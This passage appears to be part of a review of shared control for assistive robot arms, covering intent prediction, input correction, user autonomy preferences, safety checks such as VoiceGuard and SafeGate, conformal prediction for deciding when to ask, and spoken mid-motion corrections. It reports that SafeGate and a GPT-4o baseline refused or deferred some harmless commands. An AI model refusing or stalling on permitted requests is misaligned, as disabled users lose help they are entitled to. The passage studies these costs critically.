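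Thirteen people without disabilities tried three household-style tasks, including sorting toys and getting through doors. With CASPER, they succeeded in 89% of attempts and took 219 seconds on average, compared with 76% and 256 seconds when they steered everything themselves. Liu, Shah and colleagues also tested a version that chose the target by distance, as Driver Assistance does. People succeeded in only 40% of attempts with it, so help based on wrong guesses was considerably worse than no help. In a separate test of the predictions alone, methods without common-sense reasoning sometimes predicted that the user wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener, because the gripper had come closer to the box than to the pan.

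The agreement check reduced the share of wrong predictions, but it measures only whether the model is consistent. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, for example if the right cup is outside the image, so the user's yes or no is the more important safeguard.

In *Beyond Cybathlon*, Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues (2026) also switch control, but leave the fine work to the user. Their team at ETH Zurich entered the 2024 Cybathlon, a competition in which people with disabilities use assistive technology to complete timed everyday tasks. Samuel Kunz, who has very limited use of his limbs, controlled two four-legged robots with arms through a mouth-operated joystick. In an earlier race, he had spent about a quarter of his time moving a single robot into position. The team automated positioning and a few simple pickups, and Kunz kept the difficult grasps. Waiting for a robot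 to get into position then took only 7% of the time on the same tasks. In the final, the team completed eight of the ten tasks in 8 minutes 12 seconds and came third.

In one qualifying run, Kunz took manual control before a robot had quite reached its position. This crashed the automation, and he had to steer both robots by hand for the rest of the run. A user who is worried about a movement will probably take control early too, so the software has to handle that as a normal event.

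At his home, the team used one robot and added speech input. ChatGPT matched a request such as "I want to warm up my food" to an object on the robot's map, here the microwave. The robot walked to the object, and Kunz took over to handle it. Thirteen of 15 runs succeeded. In one failure, the speech recognizer misheard him and the robot walked to the wrong object. A question like CASPER's might have prevented this. According to Scheidemann and colleagues, Kunz could have taken over and finished both failed tasks manually. He rated the tasks with automated walking as less mentally demanding than two he did entirely by joystick, but the joystick tasks also needed more precision.

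### Letting a language model arrange the controls

A language model can also help by deciding what the joystick does, without moving the robot itself, as in *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Pushing the joystick up, for example, can move the gripper forward, raise it, tilt it upward or open it. GPT-4o picks one action for each of the four directions, based on a description of where the gripper and the objects are. It does this at the start of a task and whenever the user pauses for 1.5 seconds. A screen shows the current choices, and the user can change any of them with a button. A second model uses these changes as examples to write rules for later choices. LILAC, another research system, also changes what the joystick controls, but bases this on what the user says.

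Ten participants aged 21 to 25 used LAMS to pour from a bottle and put a book on a shelf, doing each task three times with the objects in different places. Their manual mode changes fell from 7.5 to 3.9 per attempt for pouring and from 6.3 to 3.3 for the book. Practice alone doesn't explain the drop, because they needed far more changes on the third attempt when they used the same model without learned rules.

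The model was poor at distinguishing rotations. When a participant needed to tilt the gripper up or down, LAMS had the movement ready 80% of the time, compared with 50% for rolling it and 40% for turning it left or right. LAMS also sometimes assigned the joystick to opening or closing the gripper when the participant wanted something else. Tao and colleagues counted these mistakes only as extra button presses, but if pushing up opened the gripper, a user trying to lift a full cup would drop it. A product should probably give "open" its own command, separate from the joystick. The 1.5-second trigger would also need adjusting for users who pause because they are tired.

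### When the robot corrects the user

In all of these systems the user corrects the robot, but the robot can also correct errors in the user's input. A sip-and-puff device, for example, is a straw that turns breath into commands. Typically, a hard sip or puff switches modes and a soft one moves the robot arm. A user who is tired or has saliva in the straw may puff too softly when trying to switch modes, and move the arm instead.

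Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, first measured how often each participant confused the commands and how often the device registered a different breath from the one intended. Their software combines these rates with the likelihood of each command at that point in the task. Suppose a hard puff switches modes and a soft puff moves the robot, and the user is 80% likely to want a mode switch and 20% likely to want a movement. If hard puffs register as soft 30% of the time and soft puffs register correctly 90% of the time, a measured soft puff scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the mode switch and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the movement. The probability that the user wanted the mode switch is therefore only 57%. The software intervenes only when its uncertainty is below a set limit, and with a cautious limit it would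 let this puff through unchanged.

When its confidence is high enough, the software can either block the user's command or replace it with the one it infers the user intended. Ten participants tried both while steering a simulated robot along a marked path. They were fastest when the software replaced commands, and they preferred this option. Blocking made them slower than having no help, perhaps because they had to stop and work out which command would be accepted. But the path was fixed, so the software could always determine the best next step, which it rarely could in a kitchen.

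*Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, a later study by Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall, used a real arm and no longer assumed that the software has information about the task. The software intervenes only if a command would lead to a collision with a known object. It then replaces the command, or blocks it if it can't infer what the user meant. Two people with spinal cord injuries each moved a cup from a shelf to a table twice with this help and twice without.

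Neither participant had a collision with assistance. Without it, one had up to two collisions per attempt and the other had five or six. The second participant also took about 350 seconds with assistance and around 490 without, although he completed only one attempt in each condition. But assistance increased mode switches overall, and both participants found the robot obstructive and didn't fully understand why it rejected their commands.

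Correcting the user's input therefore seems useful for preventing collisions, but a robot that overrides its user should at least signal that it has done so. It also needs to allow some contact, such as a cup touching the lips. Software should never reinterpret a stop command or a command that moves the arm away from the face, because obeying one by mistake usually delays the task by only a few seconds.

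### How much autonomy users want

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether users want as much automation as possible, as developers often assume. A robot arm fed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose the angle at which the fork speared the fruit, the angle at which it approached the mouth, and when to begin feeding. Other versions automated one of these three choices, with and without staged errors. Eight more people with impairments judged videos of the same trials.

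The participants had no clear preference for the more automated versions, even though they thought low autonomy took more effort than a fully automatic robot they had tried earlier. They were fairly tolerant of mistakes and would, on average, accept failure in 30% of pickups and 25% of deliveries to the mouth.

The study is weaker evidence against automation than its title suggests. It found no statistically significant differences between the levels of autonomy, but a sample of ten could easily miss a real one. Automating one of the three choices also didn't noticeably reduce the effort, so participants gained little from it. One man disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command, but he also wanted to control the speed. Another suggested that the robot act alone until it fails and then ask him what to do. A later feeding robot, which one man used at home for five days,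 also let users take more control when something unusual happened.

Several other studies suggest that people want to keep some control. Collier and colleagues summarize earlier research in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm over three weeks and were more satisfied with manual control, even though full automation took less effort. In Collier and colleagues' own experiment with 24 people from the general population, more automation improved performance at grasping objects but weakened participants' sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions cause what happens. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), users with limited arm mobility rated how much automation they wanted from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels, although the users agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential.

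Automation may not have to reduce the feeling of control. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, analyzed comments from people who had used robots that respond to natural behavior. In one system, glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone detect chewing and talking, and an Obi feeding arm waits or approaches accordingly. Of the 15 comments about responsiveness, 11 described feeling in control, although the participants gave no commands. But when the robot failed to detect that someone was still chewing, that person had to watch it closely, which undid much of the benefit. Only two of the 17 participants had motor impairments, and some of the researchers had helped build the system. People with little facial or head movement may also not produce the cues the system needs.

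The disagreement partly reflects how well the robots work and who takes part in the studies. According to *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), users tend to reject a highly autonomous robot if it makes more errors, so preferences measured with an unreliable robot may not hold for a better one. In the feeding study, participants with more severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy. Many of the newer studies relied on people who can use a joystick without effort, who may therefore underestimate how attractive automation is to somebody who can't.

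The answer may also differ for a remote operator. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 to imagine four versions of a household robot. Their statistical model predicts a sense of agency of 3.4 out of 5 when the user steers the robot, 2.5 when it acts alone after the user has taught it, and 1.5 when it runs the manufacturer's program. With an outside professional in control, the model's coefficients give about 1.4, or 2.6 if the user fully trusts outside operators. For tasks where mistakes could endanger someone's health, such as fetching medicine, participants overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves.

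The participants in Yang and colleagues' survey were not recruited for having a disability and never used a robot. They rated an imagined professional who could log in whenever the robot was on. Users would probably mind an operator less if the operator connected only when they called, but the participants did not rate that arrangement.

Taken together, these studies fit better with dividing control by type of decision than with one best level of autonomy. Users seem willing to give up steering if the robot is reliable, but many want a say in what it does, how fast it moves and when it comes close to them.

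### An allocation for drinking from a cup

In this example, a user can speak and turn her head but can't lift her arms. She has a robot arm attached to her wheelchair, a cup of water on her tray, and a remote operator on call. The division of control below is a starting point for a design team, and no study has tested it as a whole.

| Decision | Who decides | What the others may do |
|---|---|---|
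| Goal | The user asks for a drink and confirms the robot's choice of cup | The robot proposes; the operator may help to find the cup but not choose it |
| Method | The user sets the straw, side and angle once, with her therapist | The robot applies these settings; the user can change them at any time |
| Path | The robot, as far as a waiting point 15 cm from her mouth | The user can steer at any time; the operator can take over if the robot gets stuck |
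| Speed and force | The user chooses a comfortable speed below fixed limits | The robot enforces the limits; the operator can't raise them |
| Moment of contact | The user gives a signal for the last 15 cm | The robot may wait longer, for instance while she is talking, but may not start early |
| Stop | Anyone | Nobody can cancel another's stop; the arm moves again only after the user agrees |

The robot controls the path alone until the user touches the joystick. From then on, the robot's share of control, α, is at most 0.3, so she can cancel its motion if it has picked the wrong cup. The arm also stops whenever she lets go. If spasms make the joystick unreliable, she needs another way to interrupt, such as a spoken word or a head switch.

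The arm's speed should depend on how quickly the user can react. If she needs two seconds to give a signal, an arm moving at 0.10 m/s travels 20 cm in that time, more than the distance from the waiting point to her mouth. At 0.03 m/s it travels 6 cm. The final approach then takes five seconds, which may feel slow, but she can still stop the arm halfway.

Signaling before every sip takes effort, and some users will find it tedious. They could let the robot time the approach, as the glasses do for Obi, once they have seen how often it gets the timing wrong. The user should decide whether to make that change and be able to reverse it in the middle of a drink.

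If the cup slips, the operator can steer the arm clear of her face and pick the cup up again. The operator should then return it only as far as the waiting point, and the user must signal again before the arm moves the last stretch.

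## Checking the robot's understanding before it moves

In the drinking example, the user confirms the robot's choice of cup before the arm moves. This check is needed because a language model writes wrong commands as fluently as right ones. Designers should therefore treat the model's output as a proposal that a separate program, and sometimes the user, must accept before anything moves. Fixed rules can catch a command that the robot can't carry out, but catching one that would hurt this particular user also requires information about her and the room. Only she can say whether the command is what she meant, so the robot sometimes has to ask her.

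### VoiceGuard's packet and its five checks

Xiao and Cossovich built VoiceGuard around this separation. Its language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, receives audio only after the wake phrase and can call only a fixed list of functions, as in VoicePilot, a speech interface for a feeding arm. If the user was talking to a caregiver, the model should call none of them.

The function call becomes a packet with six fields, among them the target, the destination and the routine to run. A program with fixed rules then checks the packet in this order:

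1. The function and the fields match the required format.
2. The packet names a target and a destination, and neither is ambiguous.
3. A trained routine exists for the task, and the system permits the task.
4. The arm is ready, the camera can see the target, and no stop or pause is active.
5. Step size, speed and reach stay within set limits.

A packet that passes all five checks goes to the arm. If the target or destination is missing or ambiguous, the robot asks about it. If any other check fails, the robot rejects the request and the arm stays still. VoiceGuard therefore rejects a request for a cup hidden behind a cereal box, although asking where the cup is would help more. A product should at least tell the user which check failed. The program also logs every packet and its outcome, so a developer can later trace a mistake to the model or to the arm.

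The checks can't catch a mistake that still produces a valid command. If the model interprets "cup" as "cap", and there is a cap on the tray that the robot has a routine for, the packet passes the checks.

VoiceGuard's 60 test commands were ten phrasings of each of four supported requests and 20 utterances that were ambiguous or meant for somebody else. Its score of 55 out of 60 counts a needless question and a wrong packet as equal errors, although only the wrong packet can move the arm. The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries. If both success rates held for a user's requests and were independent, about 73% of requests would end with a delivered cup (55/60 × 16/20). This estimate is uncertain because 16 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%.

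No wheelchair user took part. The first author spoke the commands and knew which requests the system supports, which a new user would have to learn. Xiao and Cossovich are planning a study, now under ethics review, of how wheelchair users phrase requests and respond to questions.

### SafeGate and a cup of hot coffee

VoiceGuard would accept a request for boiling tea as long as it had a routine for the cup and could see it. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe SafeGate, which adds a check for danger. (Obi is a researcher's surname here, not the feeding arm.)

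SafeGate first gives a language model the command, a description of the room, a profile of the user and a list of the robot's abilities. The model looks for hazards at three levels. At the task level, it considers only the command, such as a request for hot coffee, which can scald people in any room. At the environment level, it also considers the room, where a dog may be lying on the robot's route. At the user level, it adds the profile, and it is instructed to report missing facts instead of assuming there is no danger. At each level, the model considers physical harm, psychological harm such as a loss of dignity, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous after-effects, such as a mug left where somebody will knock it over. It also rates the severity of each hazard and judges whether precautions can prevent it.

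Software then matches each hazard to a template from a library that the researchers wrote, drawing on ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. Each template lists the conditions that prevent its hazard. Fixed rules are then checked in order, and the first one that applies determines the decision.

The table shows how the rules apply to the request "bring the hot coffee" when the robot has no data on the user's grip strength. In this example, the model has rated a scald as severe but preventable.

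| Rule, in order | Decision if it applies | Does it apply to the coffee? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can prevent a severe hazard | Reject | No, a lid or a cooler drink would help |
| The model doesn't know whether precautions can prevent a severe hazard | Ask the user | No |
| The library has no template for a hazard | Defer until somebody adds one | No, if the library covers hot liquids |
| A critical fact is missing | Ask the user | Yes, her grip strength |
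| The model isn't sure that a hazard of the highest severity exists | Ask the user | Not reached |
| No earlier rule applies | Authorize | Not reached |

The robot might ask, "Can you hold a full mug by yourself?" If she says no, the analysis runs again with the new fact. The robot may still be able to bring the coffee, as long as it puts the mug on her tray rather than in her hand.

SafeGate writes a task's safety conditions into a contract. Invariants must hold throughout the task; for example, the lid must stay on the mug. Guards must hold before a particular action; for example, the mug must be standing on the tray before the gripper opens. Abort conditions, such as the mug slipping, halt the robot. A program checks the planned actions against the contract before the robot moves, and SafeGate rejects the command if repeated repairs don't produce a plan that passes. During the task, the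 software checks the contract again before and after each action.

This contract has gaps for a robot that carries hot drinks. If the mug tips halfway through a ten-second carrying action, the software may not detect this until the action ends. A condition about the lid also requires a camera or sensor that can detect the lid. After a violation, SafeGate accepts no further actions, which may leave the coffee held in the gripper next to the user.

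A more basic weakness is that the fixed rules rely on facts from a language model. If the model omits grip strength or doesn't mark it as critical, the coffee request reaches the last rule and the robot sets off.

Obi and colleagues tested the hazard analysis and the rules on 230 written commands, using GPT-4o as the language model. SafeGate authorized none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. Of the other six safe commands, it refused two and deferred four. GPT-4o with a single prompt also authorized no unsafe commands, but it authorized only 43 safe ones. Two systems that check commands or plans against constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, did authorize unsafe commands. SELP authorized 71 safe commands and 26 unsafe ones, and RoboGuard authorized 62 safe commands and 39 unsafe ones.

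SafeGate did much worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask. It deferred only 28% of them. GPT-4o alone deferred 91%, but it also deferred 48% of the safe commands. The coffee request in the example is ambiguous in the same way, so the real system may well have skipped the question.

The team also tried 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, and SafeGate blocked all of them. This is weak evidence that it can tell hazardous commands from harmless ones, because a system that blocked everything would have scored the same. It probably also helped that the same researchers compiled the benchmark and wrote the templates. At home, blocking 7% of harmless commands would mean about three refusals or extra questions a day for a user who makes 40 harmless requests. Some of those would require a new hazard template, which a therapist or the manufacturer would have to write, since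 a user who communicates by clicking can hardly be expected to.

### Asking always, sometimes or never

A robot can read back every instruction and wait for the user to confirm it, ask only when it is unsure, or act at once and offer an easy way to undo the action.

A robot that reads back every command doesn't have to detect its own mistakes. If it says "Bring the cap?", the user hears the mistake even if the software was confident. But the user has to answer every time, and people who almost always say yes may stop listening. Even the trained users in Stoyanchev and colleagues' simulation missed errors in plans shown on their screens.

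Whether a question saves time depends on how often the robot is wrong and how long a mistake takes to fix. Suppose it misinterprets a share p of requests, undoing a mistake takes U seconds, and answering a question takes Q seconds. If the answer always exposes the mistake, asking saves time when

p × U > Q

If the robot has a 5% chance of being wrong (p) and asking takes 4 seconds (Q), asking saves time on average only when a mistake would take more than 80 seconds to undo. If the robot slides the wrong cup across the tray, putting it back takes perhaps 20 seconds, so the robot may as well act without asking. If it brings the wrong cup from the kitchen, a second trip takes three minutes, so it should ask first. The formula doesn't apply to pouring a drink, handing over medicine or putting a spoon in somebody's mouth. These actions can't be undone, so they need confirmation even if the robot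 is almost always right.

Undo also requires the user to notice the mistake and the robot to have recorded where the object was. The undo movement can be dangerous, for instance if the user has since moved her head into the path the arm retraces.

*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest measured comparison of these policies. In the study, a feeding robot had to choose the angle at which to spear a piece of food. One version never asked the user which action to use, another always asked, and a selective version asked only if the estimated risk that its best option was wrong outweighed the predicted burden of the question.

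Nineteen people tried all three versions of the robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. The selective version asked mostly about the banana, which is soft and needs a tilted fork, and picked up the other foods on its own. Its success was 26% higher than that of the version that never asked, and it raised users' workload 47% less than the version that asked constantly. This supports selective asking, but the questions were about technique rather than what the user wanted, and 18 of the 19 participants had no mobility limitations.

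A simulation in the same study suggests that a robot may serve disabled users worse if it asks fewer questions to avoid burdening them. The researchers trained two models to predict how burdensome questions would be, one on ratings from people with mobility limitations and one on ratings from people without them. With the model trained on people without limitations, the selective robot asked about 87% of foods and reached a success score of 0.67. The other model predicted a higher burden, so the robot asked about only 33% of foods, and its score fell to 0.34. A robot that never asked scored 0.29. The simulation ran only three times per setting.

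### Conformal prediction: deciding when the robot is unsure

A robot can ask for help selectively only if it can tell when it is unsure. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, lists simple methods such as showing the language model examples of when to ask, or asking whenever its top two options have nearly equal scores. Neither method lets a team predict how many mistakes the robot will fail to catch.

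Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options that, under certain conditions, contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo.

KnowNo's language model writes four possible next actions, and software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five as in a multiple-choice test, and the software reads the probability of each answer. These probabilities are unreliable by themselves, since a model can assign 90% to a wrong action. Calibration measures how low the model's confidence in the right action tends to fall.

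To calibrate the system, the team collects N example requests and marks the correct action for each. Every example gets a score:

score = 1 − the model's confidence in the correct action

A high score means the model had little confidence in the right action. The team chooses a tolerated error rate ε and sorts the scores from low to high. The score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, is q. For a new request, the robot keeps every action for which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user to choose.

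Suppose a team has 19 examples and tolerates a 10% error rate. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th-lowest score is 0.72, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. At a 5% error rate, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, which is the highest score. If that score is 0.91, the threshold drops to 0.09. The table applies both thresholds to two invented requests.

| | "Bring the cup" | "Bring the blue cup" |
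|---|---|---|
| Confidence: blue cup | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Confidence: red cup | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Confidence: glass | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Confidence: not listed | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| With 10% errors tolerated | Asks: blue or red? | Brings the blue cup |
| With 5% errors tolerated | Asks: blue or red? | Asks: blue or red? |

With the stricter setting, the robot asks a question that would annoy anyone who has just said "blue". A 1% error rate isn't possible with 19 examples, because the cutoff would be the 20th score and there are only 19. The robot would have to keep every option and ask every time. A 1% rate requires at least 99 examples.

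If the new request comes from the same mix of situations as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions when the team sorts all 20 scores. The chance that it is no higher than the 18th-lowest of the original scores is therefore at least 18 in 20, or 90%, and whenever that happens, the correct action is in the set. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model produces larger sets and more questions.

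### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all requests, so a robot could meet it by getting 95% of drinks right and far fewer of the rare requests for medicine. The calculation also counts a wrong cup and a wrong pill as equally serious errors. A team that wants to account for the greater risk of some tasks has to calibrate them separately or always confirm them.

The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model correctly lists the objects in the room, that the arm can carry out the chosen action, and that the user answers correctly. In a kitchen trial with a real mobile robot, Ren and colleagues aimed for 85% success. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of cases but completed the task in only 76%. Without human help, it chose a correct plan in 62% of cases and completed the task in 51%.

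The robot had to ask many questions to achieve these gains. It asked for help in 67% of the kitchen trials. In another experiment, in which an arm sorted toy food over several steps, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a home robot would probably ask less often, but the people in these experiments could answer easily.

The assumption about the mix of situations is the hardest to meet in a home. A team that calibrates with typed requests learns nothing about misheard words, and one that calibrates in the morning may overestimate how well the robot understands a user whose voice is weaker at night. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its examples with the user at home. They used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. That is a lot to ask of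 a user who tires quickly. Recording ordinary requests over several weeks and having a caregiver mark the correct actions would be easier on the user, but the caregiver would need to know what the user meant.

### Fewer questions and better reasons to ask

To reduce the number of questions, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model in *CoFineLLM*, penalizing it whenever its set included a wrong action alongside the right one. At a 95% target, the model asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. It finished 50% of tasks without asking anything, compared with 41%.

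The benefit shrank as the target became stricter. At a target of 85%, the new training cut the help rate from 3.7% to 1.0%, but at 96% it cut the rate only from 14.4% to 13.3%. A robot that works near a person's face would need a strict target. The test also used a simulated grid with six basic actions, such as "turn left" and "pick up", and no instruction was ambiguous in the way everyday speech is. Wang and colleagues show that training can remove some unnecessary questions, but they have not yet shown that it can do so in a kitchen.

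*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the gap between a correct plan and a successful movement. The system generates ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, for example that the robot puts the cup in the left bin. The system then applies conformal prediction to these descriptions and to the option "none of the above".

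If one movement remains in the set, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot has probably understood the request but can't fulfill it, so it asks a person to correct the movement by teleoperation. Distinguishing the last two cases is useful because asking "which cup?" again won't help if the gripper can't hold either cup, but a remote operator might.

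Asking the model directly how confident it was worked poorly. Yuan and colleagues had more success when the model first listed what the user might have meant and then judged each movement against each meaning. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the model has to consider that the user may be left-handed, even if all ten movements go to the right. With this step, the sets contained the correct options at least the intended 85% of the time. When the model instead reasoned step by step before giving its confidence, the robot often asked in nearly every case, even clear ones. The tests used only 40 requests per task, and the tasks offered two main choices, such as a left or right bin, while a home offers many more.

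Teams should also check whether they can access the probabilities of their model's answers. Yuan and colleagues used the older Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose between movements because its interface provides these probabilities.

### Questions that are easy to answer

When the robot asks a question, the wording affects whether it gets a useful answer. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026), the robot asks about the feature that narrows down the options most, as measured by information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty after an answer.

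If four cups are equally likely to be the right one, the robot's uncertainty is two bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. Suppose two cups are red, one is blue and one is white. Asking about color identifies the right cup half the time and otherwise leaves two red cups, so on average half a bit remains and the robot gains 1.5 bits. If three of the cups are small and one is large, asking about size gains only about 0.8 bits, so the robot should ask about color.

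If two features are equally informative, the robot asks about the one that people remember more easily. To find out which features people remember best, the researchers showed 1,200 people pictures of objects online and asked them to rank the features from memory. Color ranked first for cups, and printed text ranked first for books and drinks. Size ranked last for every type of object, so "the big one or the small one?" is usually a poor question.

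In a test with photographs, the answers to short questions about one feature identified the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when the same model wrote its questions freely. The freely written questions tended to be long and to name several objects. The researchers tested only the first question, chose scenes that one good question could resolve, and left out objects that the model failed to detect. The participants were members of the Japanese public who typed or clicked at home, and no robot moved. Still, a robot could easily try asking this kind of short question.

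For a user with impaired speech, the possible answers to the robot's question should also sound different from each other. Asking her to repeat a word that the recognizer has just misheard will often produce the same error. A numbered list on the screen is safer because it is easier to train the recognizer on her saying "one" and "two" than on her naming every object in the house, and she can click instead of speaking.

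Sometimes the user leaves out the task she wants done as well as the object she means. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) uses her recent activities, conversations and requests to suggest a few tasks. The robot phrases them as yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you want me to bring you a cup?", and can add a reason, such as having seen her in the laundry room two minutes ago. It ranks the suggestions by multiplying how well each fits the situation by how likely this user is to want help with it. If bringing a cup scores 0.8 and 0.9, its combined score is 0.72, so it ranks above opening a window, which scores 0.9 and 0.3 for a combined 0.27.

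The system learns when a user wants help by comparing the tasks she does herself with those she gives to the robot. That may suit an older person who can carry a plate but not a laundry basket. Somebody paralyzed from the neck down does almost none of these tasks herself, so the robot would have little to compare. The system also requires cameras and microphones that monitor the user throughout the day, including her conversations with visitors. Aliasghari and Nejat found that personalized suggestions matched users' earlier requests better, but a user may prefer to answer one more question to keep her conversations private.

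### Pointing at the object and saying what to do with it

A user can avoid many of the robot's questions about objects by pointing. Speech is good for naming an action, and pointing for picking out one of several similar things. If she says "bring that" while pointing at the blue cup, the robot has both the action and the object. *Take That for Me* (2025) presents a system that first tries to work out what "that" refers to from several cues, and has a language model write a question only if this fails.

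Many users can't point with a hand, but some can point with their eyes or head, or choose an object on a screen. VoiceGuard doesn't accept such input, although Xiao and Cossovich cite several assistive arms that let users select a target by gaze or pointing. People also look at things they don't want, so a robot that follows gaze should highlight the object it has selected and wait for a separate signal, such as a click or the word "that".

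A screen can show the camera image with a number on each object. For someone who can only click, a highlight can move from one object to the next until they click to choose one. With four objects and 1.5 seconds on each, the highlight reaches any of them in less than six seconds. Typing "the blue one" takes Henry Evans about 12 seconds. In the formula above, a quicker answer lowers Q, so it becomes worth asking about smaller mistakes.

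Selecting an object on a screen also bypasses the speech recognizer and the model's interpretation of words like "that". It doesn't help if the right cup is outside the image, so the screen needs a "none of these" button that makes the robot look elsewhere. The software then has to keep track of the selected object. If a caregiver swaps the two cups before the arm reaches them, a robot that stored only the position will pick up the wrong one.

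### The effort of answering

A question that a healthy adult can answer in one second can tire the people these robots serve. Clinicians advise people with ALS to rest often and save their energy for the speaking that matters most, according to *Communication Support for People with ALS*. *Listening to MS* reports that fatigue affects up to 90% of people with multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease of the nervous system. If a robot reads back 40 requests a day, the user must answer 40 times, sometimes late in the evening, when her voice is weakest and the recognizer is most likely to mishear her "yes".

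Banerjee and colleagues measured this burden in an online study, but the results are not entirely clear. Participants answered a robot's questions while they did sums, transcribed videos or did nothing else. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with mobility limitations and therapists imitating such limitations rated the workload at 0.40 on average, while people without limitations rated it at 0.36. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation between ratings. Part of it may come from the questionnaire, which asked people with limitations about mental or physical effort and everyone else only about mental effort.

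The only person with a severe mobility limitation who used the feeding robot, a 46-year-old with MS, reported low effort even when it asked every time. The researchers suggest this was because the questions were simple and the person was used to asking for help all day. One session with a few pieces of fruit can't show how someone would feel after a month of questions, but this result is a reason not to assume that disabled users always want fewer of them.

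The timing of a robot's questions also affects the burden on the user. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a robot while sorting objects into categories. They reported less workload with software that had learned when to alert them than with software that used a fixed threshold or never alerted them. An assistive robot could apply the same idea by asking all its questions about a meal at the start, so that the user doesn't have to stop chewing to answer.

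The robot should not take the user's silence as a yes to save her effort. She may agree, but she may also not have heard the question, be swallowing or have fallen asleep. For an action that is easy to undo and happens away from her body, such as moving a cup on the counter, the robot could announce its plan and go ahead after a few seconds if she has agreed to this arrangement beforehand. Before moving toward her face or carrying anything hot, it should wait for her to confirm, which should take only a single click.

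## Letting the user correct a movement under way

A plan that the user has confirmed can still go wrong once the arm moves. For example, the robot may be holding the right cup but bringing the rim toward her chin, or moving faster than she likes. She could stop it and start again, but it is usually easier to say "a bit higher" and let the arm continue. The software then has to work out which part of the movement she wants to change, and by how much.

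| What the user corrects | Example | What the software has to change | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "No, the blue cup" | The target, and usually the whole plan | The gripper may already hold the wrong cup |
| Path | "A bit higher" | Some of the points the gripper will pass through | "Higher" can mean toward the ceiling or further up her arm |
| Speed | "Slower near my face" | The timing of part of the path | The arm keeps moving while she speaks |
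| Force | "Press harder" | The force the arm aims for on contact | Nobody can see it |
| Her own earlier words | "The tea, I mean the water" | The instruction, and whatever the robot has already done because of it | Some effects are permanent |

A new goal or instruction needs a new plan, whereas a change of path, speed or force only adjusts the existing one. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated household tasks, and one person sorted the failures. For slightly more than a fifth of the failed instructions, the robot had reached the right object but moved too far, not far enough or too weakly. Many of these errors could be fixed by a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", which software turned into a brief extra push on the arm. For the other failed instructions, the robot had picked the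 wrong object or abandoned the second half of a task, which a push could not fix.

Kwon and colleagues also tried this on a real arm after moving its base. In each of two tests with a familiar object, a corrective sentence raised the success rate from 10 of 30 attempts to all 30. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed every time, with or without a correction. The researchers wrote the sentences themselves after watching videos of the failures. Each sentence took them 40 to 80 seconds, whereas a user watching a spoon approach has only a second or two to respond.

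### How BRIDGE edits a plan

*Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BRIDGE, the most detailed current example of spoken correction near the body, built for scratching, feeding and washing. BRIDGE starts with a planned movement made up of waypoints, the points in space that the gripper will pass through, each with a time, a speed and a contact force.

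The language model receives a list of labels instead of these numbers. Software labels each waypoint with the nearest body part, such as the wrist, elbow or mouth, or with "none" if no body part is close. One wipe of the forearm becomes a list like "none, none, left wrist, left elbow, none". From this list, the model can infer that "my elbow" means the left one, because the plan never goes near the right.

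When the user finishes a sentence, the arm pauses. GPT-4.1 receives the labels, a transcript of the sentence and a record of the previous exchange, which lets it interpret a follow-up such as "a little bit more". It returns a short list of multipliers, and ordinary code calculates the new waypoints. A multiplier can apply to the whole movement ("move faster"), to the area around a body part, or to particular waypoints ("go faster when you move away from me").

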